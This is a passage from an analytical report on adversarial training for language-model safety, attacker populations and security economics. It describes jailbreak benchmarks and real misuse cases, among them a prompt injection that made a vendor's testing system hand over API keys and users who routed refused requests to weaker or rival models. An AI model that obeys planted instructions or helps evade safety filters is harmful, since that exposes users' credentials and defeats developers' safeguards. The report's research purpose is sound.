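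Researchers had met a similar problem in image recognition, where adversarial training pits a classifier, which labels pictures, against an attacker that alters them slightly. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) starts from a zero-sum contest in which the attacker tries to cause errors and the defender tries to prevent them. But an error either happens or doesn't, and the usual training algorithms need a quantity that changes smoothly. Developers therefore substitute a smooth penalty that is never smaller than the error. Lowering this penalty limits the classifier's errors, but an attacker can raise it without causing any.

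For example, suppose a classifier chooses among ten labels. One altered picture leaves it almost undecided, with a probability of 0.11 on the correct label, 0.09 on one wrong label and 0.10 on each of the rest. Another leads it to give the correct label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. Only the second picture causes an error, but the standard penalty, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, is about 2.2 for the first and 0.7 for the second. An attacker who maximizes this penalty therefore chooses the first picture and causes no error. Robey and colleagues conclude that the two sides should optimize different quantities, even though their underlying interests are exactly opposed. Their argument, like the gibberish argument, is about the score used in place of the real goal, not about attackers' motives.

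### How AdvGame trains

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that a model capable of writing harmful attacks on instruction is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or benign seed prompt and writes two new versions of it.
2. A judge checks whether each version keeps the seed's meaning. A version that does always beats one that doesn't.
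3. The defender writes two responses to each faithful version. It sees only the rewritten prompt.
4. The judge compares each pair of responses and picks the better deflection if the seed was harmful, or the more compliant response if it was benign.
5. The judge compares the winning responses to the two versions by the opposite standard, which decides which version was the better attack.
6. Training makes each model more likely to produce its winning texts and less likely to produce its losing ones.

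The judge compares responses because language models are better at choosing between two responses than at giving consistent scores. According to the paper, comparisons should also be harder for models to exploit than scores. The prompts and responses come from a running average of each model's recent parameters, which smooths out sudden changes in behaviour.

The table compares the original models, Self-RedTeam, and AdvGame. DAN and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and the HarmBench figures here are for disguised requests. Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests. All figures are percentages.

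| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attacks that succeeded | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak, attacks that succeeded | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN, attacks that succeeded | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildJailbreak, benign requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
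| XSTest, benign requests answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Arena-Hard score | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

Some of these figures differ from those Liu and colleagues reported, partly because GPT-4o judged these tests and partly because the AdvGame paper trained its own Llama version of Self-RedTeam from the public code.

Qwen is much safer when trained with AdvGame than with Self-RedTeam, and slightly more likely to refuse honest requests. Two of three automated attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against AdvGame, compared with 37.2% and 40.3% against Self-RedTeam. The third, which falls outside the natural-language attacks AdvGame trains for, succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame (25.3%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%).

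The Llama results are more mixed. After AdvGame training, the model answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's benign requests, which resemble attacks, down from 98.8%. The paper notes that Self-RedTeam's compliance fell almost as far, and attributes AdvGame's drop to the Llama attacker, which is weaker than the Qwen one and so gives the defender less training on hard benign prompts. That explanation is plausible, but it means that non-zero-sum payoffs alone did not prevent over-refusal.

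### How much of the gain comes from the payoffs

To find out what made AdvGame work, its designers removed or changed parts of it one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. The table also includes Self-RedTeam for comparison. The first three columns give attack success rates in per cent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
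| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No averaging of parameters | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO version | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 52.2 |

Every version of AdvGame in the table has non-zero-sum payoffs, but the version without averaging did worse than Self-RedTeam on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Scoring responses one at a time also removed most of the gain on HarmBench. Non-zero-sum payoffs are therefore not enough to produce a robust defender, and the judge and the averaging appear to matter a great deal.

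In another version, the attacker learned only to produce output in the right format, so the swapped payoffs could not influence its choice of attacks. The defender still reached an attack success rate of 5.1% on HarmBench, almost as good as the full method. Training the attacker helped more on WildJailbreak, where it cut the success rate from 16.6% to 8.5%. An attacker with reversed payoffs might have helped just as much, or it might have drifted into gibberish and left the defender worse than if the attacker had not been trained at all.

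The GRPO version comes closest to isolating the effect of the payoffs. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from numerical scores, so this version doesn't use pairwise preferences. The paper describes it as the variant most similar to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its non-zero-sum payoffs and its use of separate models. Its attack success rate on HarmBench is only 1.9 points lower than Self-RedTeam's. That difference could be due to chance. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a related method three times each, and the standard deviation on HarmBench ranged from 1.2 to 5.0 points.

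The GRPO version's much larger advantage on WildJailbreak, 22.3% to 41.1%, is the paper's best evidence that the payoffs might matter. But the separate models or the different judge could explain it equally well. On undisguised HarmBench requests, the GRPO version did worse than Self-RedTeam, 8.4% to 3.8%. With Llama, it let through 1.5% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests but answered only 45.6% of the benign ones.

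The parts of the method also interact. Averaging the parameters greatly improved the main version of AdvGame but made the GRPO version much worse, raising its HarmBench rate from 14.9% to 33.6%. Subtracting the contributions of the judge and the averaging therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the payoffs.

No run in the paper changes only the payoffs. Such a test would keep AdvGame's judge, separate models and averaging, but reward the attacker for whatever the defender's judge rated poorly. Each of AdvGame's training runs took at most 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, so the comparison would not take much compute. Until someone runs it, AdvGame is good evidence for a particular training method but tells us little about the zero-sum assumption.

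AdvGame's equilibrium analysis also gives a reason to expect a limited effect. When the defender knows the original request, its best response to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy, so the attacker's payoffs affect only which prompts the defender trains on. In practice, the defender has to infer the request from the prompt. If harmful and benign requests can lead to the same prompt, the best response depends on how often each kind does, which the attacker's payoffs also influence.

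### Other ways to set the payoffs

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft provide indirect evidence that opposed rewards can work well. Their method, AdvGRPO, also uses separate models. For a harmful request, a judge rates from 0 to 1 how far the response achieves the attacker's aim. The attacker receives this rating and the defender receives 1 minus the rating, so the two always add up to 1. The attacker receives a further reward for well-made prompts. The defender also trains on benign requests, which earn it a reward for helpfulness and don't affect the attacker's reward.

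In AdvGRPO, the attacker's and defender's main payoffs are exactly opposed, but the attacker gains nothing from gibberish. The rating measures harmful help, which is what a fraudster wants, and the defender loses only when it gives such help. AdvGame warns about a different setup, in which the attacker gains from anything that lowers the quality of the defender's response. AdvGRPO's weakness is in the defender's reward, because answering a harmful request with gibberish scores as well as offering safe advice.

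AdvGRPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on HarmBench to 8.1% when the attacker was a model of the same size, and to 4.7% when it was the larger Qwen2.5-14B. AdvGame also reached 4.7%, but the results aren't comparable because Bullwinkel and colleagues took AdvGame's figures from its paper and measured their own separately. The untrained model let through 18.8% of attacks in their test and 31.6% in AdvGame's. On XSTest, AdvGRPO answered 95.6% of benign requests and AdvGame 81.2%, but most of that gap existed before training, since each model stayed close to its own starting point. AdvGRPO did clearly worse on WildJailbreak, where 31.7% or 21.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the attacker, compared with 8.5% for AdvGame, although its untrained model also started from a higher rate. Opposed payoffs evidently don't prevent large improvements, but these results can't show which kind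 of payoff is better.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a method for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), rewards the defender for usefulness as well as safety, and gives the attacker the exact negative of the defender's average reward. An attack that makes the agent abandon its task therefore raises the attacker's reward even if nothing unsafe happens. This fits a saboteur's goals but not those of a thief, who would gain nothing from the abandoned task.

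Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, have a thief in mind. They study malicious instructions hidden in the web pages and emails that an agent reads. In one of their examples, an agent completes a purchase for its user and also leaks a one-time password. The user's task and the attack can both succeed, and they can both fail, so CoER scores them separately:

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender | Total |
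|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, task completed | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| Attack fails, task not completed | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| Attack succeeds | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The 0.05 is a small reward for producing a valid attempt. The attacker earns the same from a failed attack whether or not the user's task gets done, while the defender has a reason to complete it.

In CoER, attacks that adapt to the agent's behaviour succeeded 41.3% of the time against the original model and 0.2% of the time after training, and the share of tasks the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. But training against a learning attacker lowered the attack success rate only to 25.8%. The rest of the improvement came when the defender learned from examples in which stronger models had resisted the attacks and completed the task. Like AdvGame, CoER does not include a run with zero-sum payoffs, and neither AgentSafeEvo's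 reward nor CoER's has been tested in the other's setting.

### Two models on the same side

WaltzRL changes the game more radically by replacing the attacker with a partner. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team working mainly at Meta, uses it to train one model to answer users and another to give feedback on the answers. If the feedback model flags an answer as unsafe or needlessly cautious, it explains why, and the first model writes a revision. WaltzRL deploys both models together, whereas Self-RedTeam and AdvGame deploy only the defender.

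The answering model earns 1 for a safe response that doesn't over-refuse, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the change in that score after a revision. It earns 1 for turning a bad answer into a good one and −1 for the reverse, provided it also diagnosed the original answer correctly. The game is positive-sum because both models can gain at once. Needless refusals lower both models' rewards, so this scoring reflects the developer's interests better than a score for safety alone.

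Zhang, Wang and colleagues started both models from Llama-3.1-8B. The table averages three tests of harmful requests and two of benign ones.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model, trained on the same reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| One trained model with a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
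| Two models, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter replaces suspicious answers with refusals, which improves safety but makes the system less helpful to honest users. WaltzRL improves both safety and helpfulness. Its second model does not intervene very often, giving feedback on 6.7% of ordinary requests in AlpacaEval and on fewer than half of the prompts even in tests made up entirely of difficult ones.

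WaltzRL also includes a controlled comparison, which AdvGame lacks, and the results suggest that the choice of payoffs can make a real difference to what a model learns. One experiment rewarded the feedback model for the quality of the revised answer instead of its improvement over the first one. Average attack success rose from 3.7% to 8.4%, while refusals of benign requests fell slightly, from 7.6% to 6.7%.

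That experiment tested payoffs between two models that both work for the developer, so it cannot show whether attackers' interests oppose the developer's. WaltzRL's training used attack prompts from a fixed collection, and its safety tests also used fixed collections. An attacker that learned from the two models' mistakes might do considerably better against them.

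## Is there one attacker and one defender?

Deployed models face many attackers, who want different things and can do very different amounts of damage. Developers aren't the only defenders either, and they rarely suffer most when an attack succeeds. Treating all these people as two players distorts little if attackers are much alike or can easily change their plans, but more if each attacker sticks to one kind of crime. In 2026 AI companies published a good deal of evidence about their attackers, though it shows who they are more clearly than how common each kind is.

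### What 832 banned accounts show

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts are not a random sample, because the study left out others banned in the same period whose records lacked enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

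Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. It combines how threatening the person appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much harm followed or could have followed. Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them, so a beginner who produces a dangerous tool by accident still scores for the tool, and a criminal who has built one but has no known victim still scores for intent. The score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

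The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, so as not to compare it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and what remained. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

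What people used Claude for was a better guide to risk. Many accounts (560) used it to write malicious software, and investigators could learn little from that. Only 54 accounts used it to move around inside a network they had already entered, and these averaged 56.4 on the risk score, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The weak link between skill and risk could be partly an effect of who gets caught. If the most skilled attackers tend to escape notice, a sample of banned accounts leaves them out, and skill will look less important than it is. Better detection may also have contributed to the rise in risk, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to grow about 2.5 times from one half of the year to the other. That is a large change in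 a short time, so some of the rise is probably real. But the share of higher-risk accounts among those banned cannot show whether the total number of attackers grew.

### From spies to dating apps

Hacking is only one kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven kinds and describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table gives a selection.

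| Who | What they wanted | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers with apparent links to Russian intelligence | Government secrets and drone technology, mainly Ukrainian | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Ransom, and stolen data to sell | One breach exposed data from thousands of organisations |
| A lone French-speaking activist | To expose people linked to a political movement | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered |
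| A French advertising agency | Fees from political clients of any leaning | About 70 fake news sites |
| A Chinese app studio | Payments from users of its dating apps | At least 25,000 people reached in two weeks |
| A consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service | To build a phone surveillance system | Roughly 25 million SIM cards |
| Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba | To copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's own models | Over 151 million exchanges in three months |

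These people would not all choose the same attack, even with the same skills. The spies wanted secrets, whereas the advertising agency wrote for whichever side paid. The dating-app studio needed Claude to play thousands of invented people convincingly, and didn't need anything that looked dangerous.

Some of the people in the report are hard to call attackers. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. When it checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A group of Russian freelancers who wrote software for armed drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs. The freelancers are mixed-motive users, whose interests partly align with the developer's and partly conflict with them.

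OpenAI's cases are similarly varied. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), contains three case studies of scams, four of covert influence campaigns and one of what OpenAI calls virtual targeting. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to sway American arguments about technology. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In August, the company banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* lists romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation among the operation's methods.

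Even a single operation can include people with different motives. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre hired local researchers who apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for.

Google reports yet another mix of attackers. In February, Google (2026) said it had not seen advanced hacking groups attack leading AI models directly, but that private companies around the world frequently tried to copy Google's models. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. That report draws partly on investigations of break-ins carried out by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. These start from a victim, so they can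 reveal attackers whom no AI company has noticed.

This evidence shows that many kinds of attacker exist, but not how common each kind is. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Routine fraud may be far more common, but it is unlikely to appear in such a report. Counting accounts doesn't solve the problem either, because accounts don't correspond one-to-one with people. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news, while another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied could represent more or fewer than 832 attackers.

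### Modelling a population

One way to describe this variety is to sort attackers into types, where attackers of the same type share goals, skills and costs. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) lists questions that a realistic description has to answer, including who is hostile, what they want and why, how many there are, and what resources they have.

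If type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all attackers, and an attacker of that type causes an average loss *Lᵢ*(*d*) against defence *d*, the expected harm per attacker is

*H*(*d*) = *p*₁*L*₁(*d*) + *p*₂*L*₂(*d*) + … + *pₙLₙ*(*d*).

The defender chooses *d* to minimize *H*(*d*). A minimax defender instead ignores the shares and prepares for a single opponent who always picks whatever works best.

The small game from the beginning of the report shows how much the shares can change. In that game, the developer can check only one subject a day, and it loses 3 from unchecked help with fraud and 6 from unchecked help with hacking. Its minimax strategy is to check hacking two days in three, which holds its average loss to 2.

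Now suppose that nine attackers in ten can only commit fraud and the tenth can only hack. If the developer always checks for fraud, the fraudsters cause no loss and each hacker causes a loss of 6, so the average loss per attacker is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The minimax strategy ignores these shares and loses an average of 2, more than three times as much, because each type of attacker causes an expected loss of 2.

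This advantage disappears if enough fraudsters can also hack. Let *s* be the share of all attackers who commit fraud but can switch to hacking if it pays better. When the developer always checks for fraud, all of these attackers switch to hacking, and the average loss becomes 6(0.1 + *s*).

| Attackers who can switch | Loss if the developer always checks fraud | Loss under the minimax strategy |
|---|---|---|
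| None | 0.6 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 23% | about 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 3 | 2 |

The smaller number in each row is the best result that any odds of checking can achieve. So in this example, the zero-sum advice is exactly right once slightly more than 23% of attackers can switch, even though most attackers still have only one trade.

The evidence is mixed on which row is closest to reality. Guru and colleagues found low-skilled attackers using Claude inside networks to do work that once required an expert, which suggests that more people could switch than before. Anthropic's September report includes a criminal who had specialised in hotel-booking and financial companies and then used the same methods against AI companies, but the type of crime stayed the same. A studio with more than 20 dating apps and a paid staff is unlikely to take up espionage if its chatbots stop working.

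Expected harm also has a weakness, because rare types of attacker can dominate the sum. If one attacker in 1,000 could cause a loss of 6,000, that type would add 6 to the average, ten times the loss from all the hackers in the example. A developer would have only a handful of cases, or none, from which to estimate that type's share, and getting the share wrong by a factor of ten would make the expected harm wrong by nearly as much.

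### One training opponent and many real ones

The attacker in self-play training is not a perfect minimax opponent, so its defender doesn't get the full protection of the minimax strategy. The seed prompts and the judge's scores determine what the attacker targets. In Self-RedTeam, any harmful answer to a harmful prompt lowers the defender's reward by the same amount, whether it is an insulting joke or instructions for a weapon. Attacks then cluster around the few tactics that score best. How often the defender sees each kind of harm depends on the seeds and the tactics the attacker favors. That frequency may have little to do with how often the harm occurs in public use or how much damage it does.

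Such an opponent can miss schemes like the one in the dating-app case. Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and that no single exchange showed the deception or how the app made money. A judge that reads one prompt and one response would probably label most of those exchanges harmless. The training attacker would then get no reward for inventing the scheme, so the defender would never practise against it. More training would not help unless the judge could see more than the exchange.

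The mismatch can also make a model too cautious. The attacker in training is trained to disguise its requests, so the defender learns to treat requests that look disguised as likely attacks. If few real attackers bother with elaborate disguises, many of the requests it treats this way will be unusual questions from honest users.

The population of attackers also changes in response to the defence. One researcher in Anthropic's report spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments that would adapt bird flu to mammals. Because filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, the researcher used only its weakest ones, which the company judges gave only limited help. A platform serving dozens of life scientists arranged for a competitor's model to answer what Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts behind it in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting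 malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces the February report, notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. What an attacker loses by switching models depends on their costs and alternatives, but the developer's own figures will change either way.

Suppose a model has 90 low-risk attackers and 10 high-risk ones, and a new safeguard drives away 80 of the low-risk attackers and one of the high-risk ones. High-risk attackers now make up 9 of the remaining 19, or 47% instead of 10%, although there are fewer of both kinds. Something like this might have contributed to the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% among Anthropic's banned accounts, if its safeguards discouraged casual attackers more than determined ones. Guru and colleagues don't suggest this explanation, and their figures can't confirm it or rule it out. Whatever caused the rise, last year's banned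 accounts belong to people whom last year's defences didn't discourage, so a developer that tunes its defences to those accounts is tuning them to that group.

### Who defends and who pays

The zero-sum model merges everyone who resists an attack into one defender, who also bears the whole loss. In the dating-app case, Anthropic banned the accounts, shared its findings with the other AI companies whose models the studio used, and gave details to Apple and Google, which run the app stores. Banks and police can also act against such schemes. The people who paid to talk to invented partners bore most of the harm, and they were not among these defenders.

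In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argues that trouble is likely whenever the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. His first example is cash-machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in America, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security, but more effectively, and suffered much less fraud.

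Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software that protects their own computer, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon. Economists call a side effect that falls on other people an externality. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare insecure computers to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet don't bear the full cost.

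If a developer bears only a fixed share of every loss, and the rest is an externality, its best choices stay the same, so the zero-sum model can still hold. Those choices change once safeguards cost money. Spending 20 to prevent a loss of 100 is worthwhile for society but not for a developer that bears only 10 of the loss.

The developer's choices can also change if it bears a larger share of one kind of loss than another. In the earlier population, where 90% of attackers commit fraud, 10% hack and nobody can switch, lawsuits and lost customers might make the developer pay for all the damage from hacking but only a tenth of the damage from fraud.

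| Policy | Average loss to everyone | Average loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always check fraud | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always check hacking | 2.7 | 0.27 |

The developer does better by always checking hacking, but this makes the total loss 4.5 times as large. A developer that understands the attackers and cares about safety can still make this choice if it counts only its own losses. Real harms probably also differ in how much of the loss falls on the developer. When a rival laboratory copies a model, the developer bears much of the loss, whereas the loss from a romance scam falls mostly on the victim.

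Having several defenders creates another problem, because each may rely on the others. Anderson and Moore give the example of a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch. If two champions settle the war in single combat, only the best knight counts. In a war of attrition, everyone's efforts add up. They also describe Varian's model, in which the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work when efforts add up, and the rest free-ride. When the weakest effort decides the outcome, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of safety, and adding more parties makes the system less reliable.

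AI misuse resembles the siege in one respect, since a fraudster refused by four models needs only a fifth that will help. The most permissive developer then sets the level of protection for all of them. But a scam email has to get past a mail filter, the recipient and a bank, and any one of them can stop it. Suppose that the model helps with half of a fraudster's requests, the filter lets through a tenth of the emails, and the bank lets through 40% of the payments that deceived recipients try to make. If each defence fails independently and every recipient falls for the scam, 2% of attempts succeed. Halving any one of the three rates halves the total, so the best choice is whichever halving costs least, no matter who has to make it. A game in which the developer is the only defender leaves out options such as a better mail filter.

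### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), take this reasoning further and argue that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may contain only a reminder about a deadline. The harmful content is in the web page or file, which the model writing the email does not have access to. To refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all, which would block a lot of legitimate work. Mail scanners can inspect the attachment and check the link against lists of dangerous addresses.

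They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which they think models should refuse to produce. They also see an advantage in watching accounts over time. An investigator who can read hundreds of requests, and perhaps see the resulting campaign on social media, has far more information than a model that must judge each request as it arrives. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish between a model, the product built on it, and the wider system, which includes monitoring and the staff who run it. They note that a deployed system can find and ban malicious users, which a model alone can't do.

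*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Anthropic's cases from 2026 support this more moderate view. The dating apps fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well, because no single exchange revealed the fraud. Hacking fits it less well than it did in 2024. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report, Claude carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of only writing text for someone to use later. A model searching a stranger's network has much more evidence of what is happening than one asked to write a polite email.

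Bans also have limits. Banning the consultant who built a surveillance system in Mali with Claude's help did not shut the system down, because it runs on its owner's computers with other models. Outsiders also sometimes notice misuse that a developer has missed. Anthropic first found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group of investigators.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that moving defences downstream places a great burden on the rest of society, for example when everyone has to learn that a realistic video may be fake. They argue that developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden because they profit from the beneficial uses, but that the law has no tool to make them. According to Anderson and Moore, legal theorists have long held that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. That might be the mail provider for a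 phishing email, or the agent's developer for an intrusion by an AI agent.

### When the user is honest

In the cases above, the attacker is the model's user. CoER instead trains against attacks from an outsider, who plants instructions in what an honest user's agent reads. Such attacks also happen outside the laboratory. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system. The system followed them and handed over the vendor's credentials, including keys to models from several companies. A later campaign from the same source attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which they never got.

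The vendor had deployed the system for honest reasons, so this case has at least three parties. The payoffs in this table are invented.

| What the agent does | Outsider | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the user's task and ignores the planted text | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Finishes the task and also obeys the planted text | 5 | −7 | −2 |
| Stops work | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The payoffs add up to 4, −4 and −2, so the game is not zero-sum. Merging the user and developer into one defender doesn't make it zero-sum, because the outsider gets nothing in both the first and third rows, while the user and developer do much better in the first. An agent that stops whenever it meets something suspicious denies the outsider a gain but leaves the user's work unfinished. It would also give anyone who only wanted to disrupt that work an easy way to do it.

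Self-RedTeam's training does not prepare a model for this choice. Its defender receives one prompt, and the judge labels the whole prompt harmful or benign. Here the agent's input contains instructions from both an honest user and a thief. The agent should do what the user asks and ignore the thief, so it can neither refuse the whole input nor comply with all of it. CoER comes closer to the real problem because it scores the user's task and the attack separately.

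The vendor could also have protected itself by keeping its most valuable keys where the testing system couldn't reach them, whatever model it used. Once keys are stolen, the harm spreads to people who took no part in the exchange. Anthropic points out that the thief runs up charges on the owner's account and acts under the owner's name. To the developer, the misuse then appears to come from the honest customer.

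## How do the costs of attack change what a defence must achieve?

When attacks cost something, a defence can work by making misuse unprofitable, even if a determined person could still get through. The zero-sum model leaves this out because it assumes an attacker with no costs and no alternatives. Researchers in security economics studied attackers' costs long before chatbots existed, and much of their reasoning applies to language models. It also explains when costs stop protecting anyone, which matters more now that AI is making many attacks cheaper.

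### An attacker who never gives up

*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) begins with the traditional way of describing a threat, in which Alice has something to protect and Mallory has a list of possible attacks. Alice is safe if she blocks every attack on the list, and she has to block them all if Mallory keeps trying until one works.

In the zero-sum model, if Alice closes 99 gaps out of 100, Mallory uses the last one, so Alice is no better off than if she had closed none. She also has no basis for deciding which gaps to close first. Likewise, in the self-play theorem of Liu and colleagues, a defender with a single unsafe response can score as badly as one that helps with every harmful request, though the two would differ enormously in public use.

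Herley's main objection to the traditional model is that there are too few attackers for most people to have a persistent one of their own. The internet had about two billion users at the time. Even if there were two million criminals, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, users would outnumber them by 1,000 to one. The model also can't explain why most people ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm.

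The argument from numbers doesn't apply directly to language models, because there are only a handful of leading developers and all of them surely have persistent attackers. Herley's analysis of costs is more useful, because a criminal who gets help from a model usually still has to find victims and take their money.

### When an attack pays

Herley assumes that a criminal who wants money will attack only if

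E{*G*} − *C* > 0,

where E{*G*} is the average gain from an attack, counting the failures, and *C* is the cost. The cost includes finding victims and turning whatever the criminal steals into money.

Stolen access to a bank account is hard to turn into money because banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves therefore recruit people known as money mules, who receive the stolen funds and send them on by a method that banks can't reverse. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. These figures are old and may understate what criminals can earn today.

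Herley argues that online attacks cost something, because if they were free, criminals would attack everyone continuously and spam would crowd out all other traffic.

How costs grow matters as much as how large they are. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost:

*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2 · *C*(*N*).

Sending the same fake bank email to millions of people is scalable, but researching each recipient first is not, because the cost rises in proportion to the number of people. Scalable attacks reach nearly everyone, but they are conspicuous and so attract both defenders and rival criminals.

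An attacker who spends effort on each victim has to choose victims carefully. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), argues that such attacks are profitable only when a few people are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so a criminal who targets only them ignores almost everyone.

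### Finding the people worth attacking

Let *d* be the share of people who would be profitable victims, and *T* the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker can't see who is profitable, but can see signals such as a person's occupation or postcode. By Bayes' theorem, when *d* is small, the chance that a person with a given signal is profitable is roughly

*d* × P(signal | profitable) / P(signal | unprofitable).

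If a fraction *d* of people are profitable to attack and at least a fraction *T* of attacks must succeed, the signal an attacker uses to choose targets must be at least *T*/*d* times more common among profitable people than among unprofitable ones. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, so the signal must be at least 0.05/0.0001 = 500 times more common among profitable people.

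In a city of a million people, 100 would be profitable to attack. If half of them shared a signal with only 0.1% of everyone else, it would pick out 50 profitable people and about 1,000 unprofitable ones, which is close to the one in 20 that the attacker needs. Few real signals are that good. Herley gives the example of mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5 between the two rates. A signal that accurate would find 94 of the 100 profitable people, along with about 65,000 others. Only one attack in 690 would succeed, and the attacker would lose money.

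### Attacks that work but don't pay

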